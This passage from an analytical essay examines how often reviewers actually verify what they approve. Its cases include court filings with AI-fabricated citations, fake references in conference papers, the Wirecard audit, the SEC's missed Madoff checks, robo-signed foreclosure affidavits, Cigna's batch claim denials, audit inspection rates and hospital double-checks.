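Errors can get past even a large firm, which has more people to catch them. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy case. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the apology that a partner, Andrew Dietderich, sent to the judge nine days after the filing. The firm required two training modules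 on AI, and its office manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", but Dietderich admitted that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. A separate procedure for reviewing citations missed both the hallucinations and some ordinary human errors. The corrections, about 40 across several documents, fixed errors such as wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that weren't in the cases.

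In the first of these failures, clearly nobody checked. The second is harder to classify. A reviewer who looks up a cited case could easily miss a wrong page number, but would almost certainly notice if the case didn't exist. Dietderich's account fits either a hurried review or one in which people signed off without looking. Either way, the firm's written rules would have impressed anyone who asked about its oversight of AI, which is the danger Manheim and Homewood warned about.

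Judges' chambers have failed in the same way. In July 2025, a law clerk to Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify. This draft was put on the public docket without any of that review. The defendants asked the court to clarify and correct the order, and a replacement appeared three days after the original.

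In the same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after lawyers pointed out errors in it. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the opinion had gone out before the usual review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two judges' orders, which included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations from defendants. Neals now bans AI in drafting opinions and requires several levels of review. Wingate requires a second clerk to review each draft independently and has every cited case printed out and attached. The printouts should work well against fabricated cases, because nobody can print a decision that doesn't exist and the judge can quickly see whether one is missing, but they don't prove that anyone read the cases.

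Opposing lawyers sometimes don't check citations either, though they would seem to have the most reason to, since exposing a fake case can discredit an opponent and win an award of legal fees. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, decided in Minneapolis in November 2025, a lawyer answered a brief without noticing that it cited nonexistent cases. The judge called this "troubling" and objected to being left as the last line of defence, but imposed no penalty because that lawyer had cited no fake cases himself. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several similar rulings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabrications but refused to award fees to the other side, who seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court.

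In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without questioning them, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial judge adopted it. The opposing lawyer's client appealed because the ruling relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that it did, but held that the client had given up the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the order. Both lawyers and the judge could have looked up the two cases in a few minutes, and the opposing lawyer had two chances to do so.

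Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers may once have looked up an opponent's citation only if it seemed odd or supported an unusual point. That was sensible when hardly anyone invented cases, but it works badly for citations from language models, which invent cases that look ordinary and support routine points.

Plenty of opponents do check the filings against them. Cleveland took about two weeks to tell a federal court that a brief against it cited four nonexistent cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The lawyer was ordered to produce the cases and submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and other misconduct. But such cases become known only after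 someone checks, so neither this case nor the dog custody case is much evidence of how often opponents check.

### The reasons lawyers gave

Liu and colleagues point to three cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. In a Delaware case, the local counsel (the lawyer who represents an out-of-town team before the local court) said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, $3,000 each. An Oregon court, however, ordered a local lawyer who had failed to "meaningfully participate" to pay more than $14,000.

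Others thought the check had already happened. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed that her AI tool was connected to her firm's subscription to the legal database Westlaw and checked its own citations. She was wrong, and eight filings cited nonexistent authorities, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. In an opinion from the New York courts, a supervising lawyer stated that nothing at his level of review had suggested that an employee was misusing AI. This is probably true, which suggests that his review did not include checks that would have revealed the misuse. Each of these people relied on an earlier check that nobody had made, so another layer of the same kind of review would not have helped.

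Lawyers give these explanations while facing punishment, so they have reason to choose the most forgivable one, and a Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern. Lack of time is also an odd excuse for skipping a 20-minute job. We can use the rule for a single reviewer to estimate whether skipping it was in the lawyer's interest. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The newest, GPT-5.1, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, either by inventing the case or by attaching the wrong name to it. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one bad one. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking all ten costs $100. In Vaquill AI's tally, the median payment in the American lawyers' cases that involved money was $3,000. Skipping the check saves the lawyer money on average only if a brief with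 a bad citation has less than about a 1 in 15 chance of leading to such a payment.

That calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension, all of which favour checking. A lawyer might still expect to get away with not checking. But the explanations above suggest that many lawyers never made this calculation, because they thought the citations were already sound. They greatly underestimated the error rate until an opponent or a judge corrected them.

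Some lawyers skipped the check again after someone had told them about an error, so ignorance can't explain why they skipped it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but did not fix what the filing wrongly said about those cases. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them. In these cases someone had detected the errors, but the last factor failed because the people who had to act on the finding still didn't open the sources.

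### Whether penalties have slowed the cases

Willison, a programmer who wrote about *Mata* when it happened, had hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but by May 2025 was calling that hope naive. Courts have since imposed harsher penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes rulings from the first quarter of 2026 in which one lawyer lost the right to practise in a federal district for three months and another had to pay more than $55,000 in fees. Most penalties are much smaller. In Vaquill AI's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers include a dollar amount, and 116 record a professional sanction.

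The cases still multiplied. American federal courts dealt with 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. The numbers started to fall only after that. Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November.

Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. More than 200 of the older decisions therefore seem to have been added after that. The drop between the first and third quarters is only 86 cases, so a similar delay could account for much of it.

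If the fall is real, the number of cases per AI-assisted brief has probably fallen faster than the total, because lawyers' use of AI has continued to grow. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Fear of penalties could explain the fall by making lawyers check more, but so could tools that invent fewer cases. Charlotin gives most of the credit to the tools.

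Liu and colleagues found too little improvement to support that explanation. In their test, the share of bad citations fell from about 25% in early versions of ChatGPT to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also put more citations in each document and used less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The test included no models released after late 2025 and no assistants that search a legal database before answering, and these may do better.

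If the tools are responsible for the improvement, lawyers may be checking no more than before and getting into trouble less often. Looking up whether a cited case exists would also miss the errors that remain. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, and notes that AI can cite a real case for a point it doesn't make. It is even harder to judge whether penalties have worked, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them.

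### Fabricated references in scientific papers

With scientific papers, unlike the court records, researchers can calculate how common errors are, because they can download every paper from a conference and test every reference, whether or not anyone has complained.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found the fabricated citations in 53, about 1.1% of those it scanned. If the scanned papers have around 40 references each, roughly 1 reference in 2,000 was fake. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

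According to Ansari, the fakes defeat the shortcuts reviewers use because they combine several plausible features, such as familiar authors, a suitable title and a working link. A search would still have exposed most of them, since in 66 of the 100 the model had invented the whole reference. Reviewers should have caught a few just by reading the reference list. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited a paper to John Smith and Jane Doe. Hijacked identifiers, where a real link leads to the wrong paper, can fool someone who checks quickly, but Ansari lists them as the main fault in only 4 of the 100 and as a secondary fault in another 29.

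Authors can revise a paper after acceptance, so some of these references may have been added after review. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ansari also mentions more than 50 hallucinations in papers still under review at another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10.

The reviewers had understandable reasons for not checking every reference. At two minutes a reference and 40 references a paper, a reviewer would spend about 120 hours on searches for every affected paper found. Checking a sample doesn't help much, since 92% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes. A reviewer who looks up five of 40 references has a 12.5% chance of finding the fake if there is only one. Reviewers are unpaid, and since a false reference often doesn't affect a paper's results, they may do more good by spending those hours on the methods. Conferences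 have much less excuse, because they could run an automatic checker on every submission.

Conferences in computational linguistics had a higher rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles in the reference lists with databases of known papers, and the researchers then manually checked the 2,950 papers that cited unmatched titles. They found at least one nonexistent reference in 295 papers. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. The researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and regard these figures as a lower bound. They think reviewers are increasingly likely to miss these references, because reviewers must read papers on unfamiliar topics to a deadline, and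 a late review can get their own submission rejected.

People were copying references without checking them before chatbots could write any. Xu and colleagues tested 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences and found that 1.07% had an invalid reference, counting wrong titles as well as untraceable works. The yearly share was between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. The same wrong title for a real paper appears in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues suspect it came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviews. Each group of authors seems to have pasted it in without checking it against the real paper. Copying unchecked references from a database did little harm, since the cited paper was usually real.

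In the largest study, which extends well beyond computer science, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They drew the papers from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before publication. Some references match no database for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots and treated the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

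The rise in fabricated references is more certain than their current rate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a Columbia University group's audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found a nonexistent reference in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. But Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central works out to one fabrication for every seven papers, at about 51 references per paper. The two results are far apart even if affected papers contain several fakes each. The Columbia group tried to separate real fabrications from formatting errors and probably missed some fakes. Zhao and colleagues counted any growth in unmatched titles, which could include real works that databases index badly, so their figure is probably somewhat too high.

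Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in papers sent to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. They traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabrications remained. Editing and peer review therefore removed at most about 15%, since authors may have dropped some of those references for unrelated reasons.

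None of this shows how often authors check references, because the share of fakes in published papers also depends on how many references AI supplied. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references, and even the best invented 14% of them. If AI supplied 2.8% of the references on arXiv, invented 14% of those, and no author checked any, 0.39% of all the references would be fake, which is the rate Zhao and colleagues observed. The rate would be the same if AI supplied 28% of the references and authors caught nine-tenths of the fakes.

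### What authors and reviewers report

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers through social media and by emailing 300 authors and conference committee members, and received 94 usable replies. Among those who answered a question about AI, 87.2% said they used it in their research. Most (86.7%) said they verified AI-supplied citations. But 41.5% of all respondents admitted to copying entries in BibTeX, a standard format for references, without checking them, and 17.3% of AI users admitted to citing papers that an AI suggested without reading them.

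Xu and colleagues suspect that people overstated their diligence, which is possible, but the first two answers don't contradict each other. A researcher can confirm that a paper exists and then paste in its Google Scholar entry without reading the entry. That is reasonable if they found the paper there, but citing a paper without having read it is harder to defend.

Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a reference was fake. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could put the true share who don't check thoroughly anywhere from about 59% to 88%, and people who care about citations may have been more likely to reply. "Not thoroughly" also includes reviewers who look up a few references that seem odd. Still, people rarely exaggerate their own negligence, so thorough checking does not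 seem to be the norm among reviewers like these.

Among respondents, 76.6% called hallucinated citations a major problem or a critical crisis, but 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, while 3.2% said reviewers are. That division of labour is fair if authors check, but it gives reviewers little reason to look even when they suspect that authors don't. If they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents would ignore it or look it up without telling anyone.

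### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Medical journals ran a more direct test long before language models could write papers. Editors put known errors into a manuscript and sent it out for review, so they knew how many errors there were and which reviewers had the chance to find them.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference to how many weaknesses they found.

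*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, or 29%. Three reviewers who each found a random 29% would together find about 64%, but in practice they would find fewer because reviewers often miss the same errors. Some reviewers received training between papers, either in a workshop or through self-study materials, but it improved their results only slightly.

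These errors were much harder to find than a fake citation because they were faults in a study's design, analysis or reporting, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which no database search would reveal. The figures combine the check rate with the detection rate, since a reviewer who skimmed the methods and one who studied them but saw nothing wrong would return the same report. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed the biased assignment, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Some of that second group may have read less closely, or they may have read just as closely and seen no reason to reject the paper because they missed the fault.

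## Investigations after failures: auditors, regulators and insurance doctors

After a large enough failure, investigators can obtain emails, unsent letters and sworn testimony that show whether a reviewer checked the work or only signed off on it. Such records exist for an auditor that approved accounts listing cash that didn't exist, a regulator that missed a famous fraud, bank staff who swore to the contents of files they hadn't read, and doctors who rejected insurance claims in bulk.

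### Wirecard and the bank nobody asked

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved its financial statements for a decade. Wirecard claimed that a trustee held up to €1 billion for it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.

EY could have checked this by asking OCBC for the balance in writing. According to Financial Times reporting in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, it did not do so between 2016 and 2018, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. A senior auditor at another firm called independent confirmation of bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". The report relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the audit, but according to Fortune (2020),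 OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence. But even if those laws had stopped OCBC from answering, EY would have learned that it had no independent evidence that the money existed.

EY did ask the trustee about the cash. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he nearly exposed the fraud in March 2016, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had not coordinated their stories. Wirecard's managers hurried to find an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. His answer was false, but EY had asked the person whose word needed checking.

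Wirecard then said that it had moved the money in late 2019 to banks in the Philippines. EY saw account statements from those banks too. KPMG, another of the big four firms, carried out a special audit and could not confirm that the money existed. Then in June 2020 the banks told EY that the statements were fake, and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts.

EY said that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud". That is a better defence of its work on the Philippine papers, where somebody forged the evidence, than of its work on OCBC, where it never asked the bank directly. Asking isn't foolproof, but a fraudster would then need an accomplice inside the bank to send a false reply.

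Lack of effort doesn't explain the failure either. According to The National, an EY partner said the firm had added staff and hours to its audit of the 2018 accounts and found no basis for refusing to sign. Even with the extra hours, EY did not get a confirmation from OCBC.

Wirecard paid EY nearly €10 million for its audits over the decade. A delayed audit would also have hurt Wirecard badly. When EY finally withheld its signature, the shares fell 60% in a day and Wirecard warned that lenders could recall billions in loans, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. An auditor who insisted on a letter from OCBC in 2017 would have risked a quarrel with a valuable client over money that, as far as they knew, was probably there.

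### Madoff and the records the SEC could have requested

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to trade shares and options for them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, could have checked whether he held the shares by asking the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps records of what each American broker holds.

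The SEC's Inspector General told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The agency carried out two investigations and three examinations but never verified his trading through an independent third party.

Consultants working on the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) later made the missing check, comparing Madoff's claimed holdings with records at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). For 26 January 2005, Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC had records of 90,200, most of which probably belonged to a separate part of his business. Examiners would have needed to choose a date when Madoff claimed to own shares, because on some days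 the fund's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions outside the SEC's authority could also hold.

SEC staff came close to exposing him several times.

| When | What staff did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Sought DTC's records | They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2003 | Drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulator, NASD, for trading data | They never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
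| 2005 | Asked Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his trades, about his trading | Barclays reported no recent transactions, and nobody followed this up |
| From 2006 | Asked NASD whether Madoff held options on a certain date | NASD reported that he held none, and nobody followed this up |

In 2003 nobody made the check. In 2005 and after 2006, staff made one and received an answer that should have alarmed them, but they failed to act on it. The Barclays reply did leave open one innocent explanation, because it mentioned that a British affiliate also dealt with Madoff, but the examiners never contacted the affiliate.

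The SEC's staff had no stake in Madoff's success, and Kotz found no evidence that money or personal connections had influenced their work. The staff were inexperienced, and in the 2004 and 2005 examinations they were mainly looking for a different offence, trading ahead of clients' orders. They accepted Madoff's implausible answers. Supervisors moved the 2004 team to a project on mutual funds, and it never returned to Madoff. The 2005 team feared legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him.

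Madoff himself thought the check was obvious. When he gave SEC investigators his DTC account number in 2006, he expected them to call on the Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. The SEC didn't check, and he remained free until he confessed in December 2008.

Investors had far more to lose than the SEC's examiners, but could not see the clearing records, which were available only to the SEC, the self-regulator, the Nasdaq exchange and DTC's parent company. Some private firms did basic research and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise, because his returns were too steady and nobody could find the other side of his options trades. Other investors took comfort from the SEC's examinations, which Madoff mentioned to hesitant clients. They were worse off than if the SEC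 had never examined him, because the examinations reassured them without ever testing his trades.

### Sworn statements about unread files

In about half of the American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears to know from the records that the borrower is behind on payments and how much they owe. Courts routinely decide these cases without a trial, so the affidavit takes the place of a witness. "Robo-signing" means signing such documents without checking them.

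Checking an affidavit meant comparing it with the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed for the lender GMAC, testified in Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) that he received about 400 documents a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He had three days' training and knew that judges relied on what he signed. He said that his staff didn't verify the figures, but that he compared the affidavits with the company's computer system himself. The inspector general of HUD, the US housing department, concluded from his testimony that he routinely signed without verifying the information. An employee of another bank, OneWest, testified to spending "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, according to depositions collected by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom.

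The clearest evidence about why people didn't read the files comes from the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Some signers at Wells Fargo admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. They told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008, an email cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 1–2 and encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for a batch that often contained more than 100 affidavits, or less than 18 seconds each.

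One manager at Wells Fargo then tried to show how many staff the work required. She and her team began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it. She planned to do this for two weeks, but within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading. Each affidavit might have been quick to check, but the department didn't have enough people to check them all.

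Bank of America also rewarded speed. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), the bank gave a notary, whose job was to witness signatures, a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and judged the notary's performance by it. Reviewers for the inspector general also tried to verify 36 affidavits from JPMorgan Chase. The bank could produce supporting records for only four, and three of those contained errors in late charges or interest. In seven affidavits from Bank of America, the reviewers found interest errors ranging from $16 to $470.

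The banks maintained that they had not evicted anyone who deserved to stay. Most of the borrowers may well have been behind on their payments, and the errors at Bank of America were small. But the people who swore to the debts hadn't checked them, so if the banks were right, it was because their other records were sound.

The borrower bore the loss if an affidavit was wrong, and the lender saved on staff and foreclosed sooner. A government insurance programme also covered many of these mortgages. Over two years it paid the five largest firms more than $4.1 billion on 34,357 homes they had foreclosed on through the courts.

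The practice came to light when Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner without pay, noticed Stephan's name on several documents and decided to question him under oath, according to ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered ‘Robo-Signer,’ Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. Publicity did not end the practice. In 2011, Reuters identified at least six known robo-signers who had each signed thousands of mortgage documents in recent months. In 2012, the five firms agreed to a $25 billion settlement, which also prohibited them from paying staff by volume in ways that encourage undue haste.

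### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Insurance laws in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

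A system called PXDX made this possible by comparing each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay and flagging any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The program checked only whether two codes matched. The doctors were supposed to add medical judgment about the patient, which requires reading the file.

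Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth. At $200 each, reviewing all 300,000 claims would have cost $60 million. Cigna had previously paid many small claims without reviewing them, which was reasonable because Cigna bore the cost of its own mistakes. With PXDX, it denied claims without reviewing them, so patients paid for the mistakes instead.

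Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. In its presentation, Cigna acknowledged "a negative customer experience". It also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PXDX cases.

Few of the errors came back to the doctors who had signed the denials. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Across a wider group of American insurers, patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. ProPublica reported that in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about 16% of all such refusals were reversed. PXDX handled a different kind of claim, so its error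 rate could be higher or lower.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one patient who did appeal, after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. This check reached the wrong result, and an outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

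Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers, which came from an internal spreadsheet that former Cigna doctors helped interpret. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna plan members have sued in California, arguing that the system violates the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

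### What a reviewer risked by looking

In these cases, reviewers had to weigh the expected loss against the work or conflict that an answer could create, as well as the time needed to ask. A letter to OCBC would have taken EY almost no effort, but an unsatisfactory reply would have meant a fight with the client and perhaps the collapse of the company. The SEC's letter would have brought in a mass of trading data that somebody had to analyse.

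Reviewers' pay arrangements don't explain all of these failures. Being paid by the companies it audited may help explain EY's conduct, and the bank employees and insurance doctors worked for firms that gained when they worked quickly. But Madoff didn't pay the SEC, and its staff still didn't ask the decisive question for 16 years. Paying reviewers from an independent source removes one reason to overlook problems, but it doesn't give them a reason to check carefully.

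The signatures were useful even when no one had checked anything, and organisations that need only the signature have little reason to pay for the check. EY's opinion helped Wirecard keep its loans, an affidavit spared a lender a trial, and a doctor's name on a denial appeared to satisfy state law. Like the lawyers who signed a colleague's brief, the people who relied on these signatures could seldom tell whether anyone had checked.

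### How often inspectors find a gap

Hindsight makes all these omissions look worse. An investigator who knows that the money was missing can work backwards to the one letter that would have revealed it. The auditor had many balances to confirm and no reason to single out that one. The SEC's examiners were busy with other high-profile projects in 2004. But some people had recognised the missing step before the failures came to light. Examiners had drafted the letter to NASD, and a Wells Fargo manager had tried reading the affidavits.

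Selection bias is harder to correct for. Nobody opens an inquiry when an auditor writes to a bank and confirms that the money is there, so we can't infer from four scandals how often reviewers skip such checks.

Routine inspections give better evidence than investigations after failures because the number of audits inspected is known, so a deficiency rate can be calculated. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of audits each year. It reports a "Part I.A deficiency" when the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms, and the PCAOB gives a rate for all inspected firms up to 2024.

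| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | not available |

The 2025 rates are based on 64 audits at each of the Big Four, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

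These rates count audits with at least one serious gap, whether the auditor omitted a test or did it badly. Each audit involves a great many checks, so the rates don't measure how often auditors skip them. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common gaps included failing to test data or reports that the auditor's other tests relied on, which is similar to accepting a trustee's screenshots. The PCAOB also chooses which audits to inspect largely by risk, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. PCAOB (2026), the report on Deloitte, notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. The figures are often right even when evidence is missing, which helps explain why auditors can go without it for years.

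It is also unclear how much audits have improved. EY attributes the fall in its own rate, from 28% to 5% in one year, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) casts doubt on the Big Four's improvement. It calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the improvement was random, and estimates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% rather than 8%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings proposed by inspectors, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

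Fewer findings could mean that auditors are checking more or that the regulator is checking less, and the published rates don't show which. The audit committees of the companies concerned could find out more, because the rules allow audit firms to show them the draft findings.

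## Reviewers observed at work: hospital double-checks and code review

To calculate a check rate, researchers have to count both the items that reviewers checked and the ones they didn't. Court records and investigations seldom allow this, but researchers have done it for two kinds of routine work. In hospitals, observers have followed nurses and recorded each check as it happened. Many software projects discuss and approve changes in public, so researchers can go through thousands of changes, including those nobody commented on.

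### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse reads the chart and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Suppose a child should get 5 ml and the first nurse has drawn up 50 ml. A second nurse who calculates the dose alone will probably get 5 ml and notice the mismatch. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says it should be 50 ml, and the second nurse may just confirm that it contains 50 ml.

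*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) reports on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. Observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed the nurses on nine wards. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure in detail with a flow chart.

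| What happened when policy required an independent double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was 93.5% if any check of the dose by a second nurse counted, but 1% by the hospital's own definition. The 1% figure is strict because one primed step made the whole check count as primed, so many of these checks may have been partly independent. On the other hand, nurses who know someone is watching are likely to follow the rules more closely than usual.

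A check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse, so the nurses weren't avoiding work. Across the hospital, checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day, at a cost of roughly A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook and colleagues question whether independent checks on this scale are practical on busy wards.

### Whether double-checks reduced errors

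A researcher who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Among doses for which policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 that didn't. The rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Most of the faulty doses had little potential for harm.

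Only 231 doses went without a complete double-check, so the comparison is too imprecise to prove that the checks were useless. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double-check could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher than without one.

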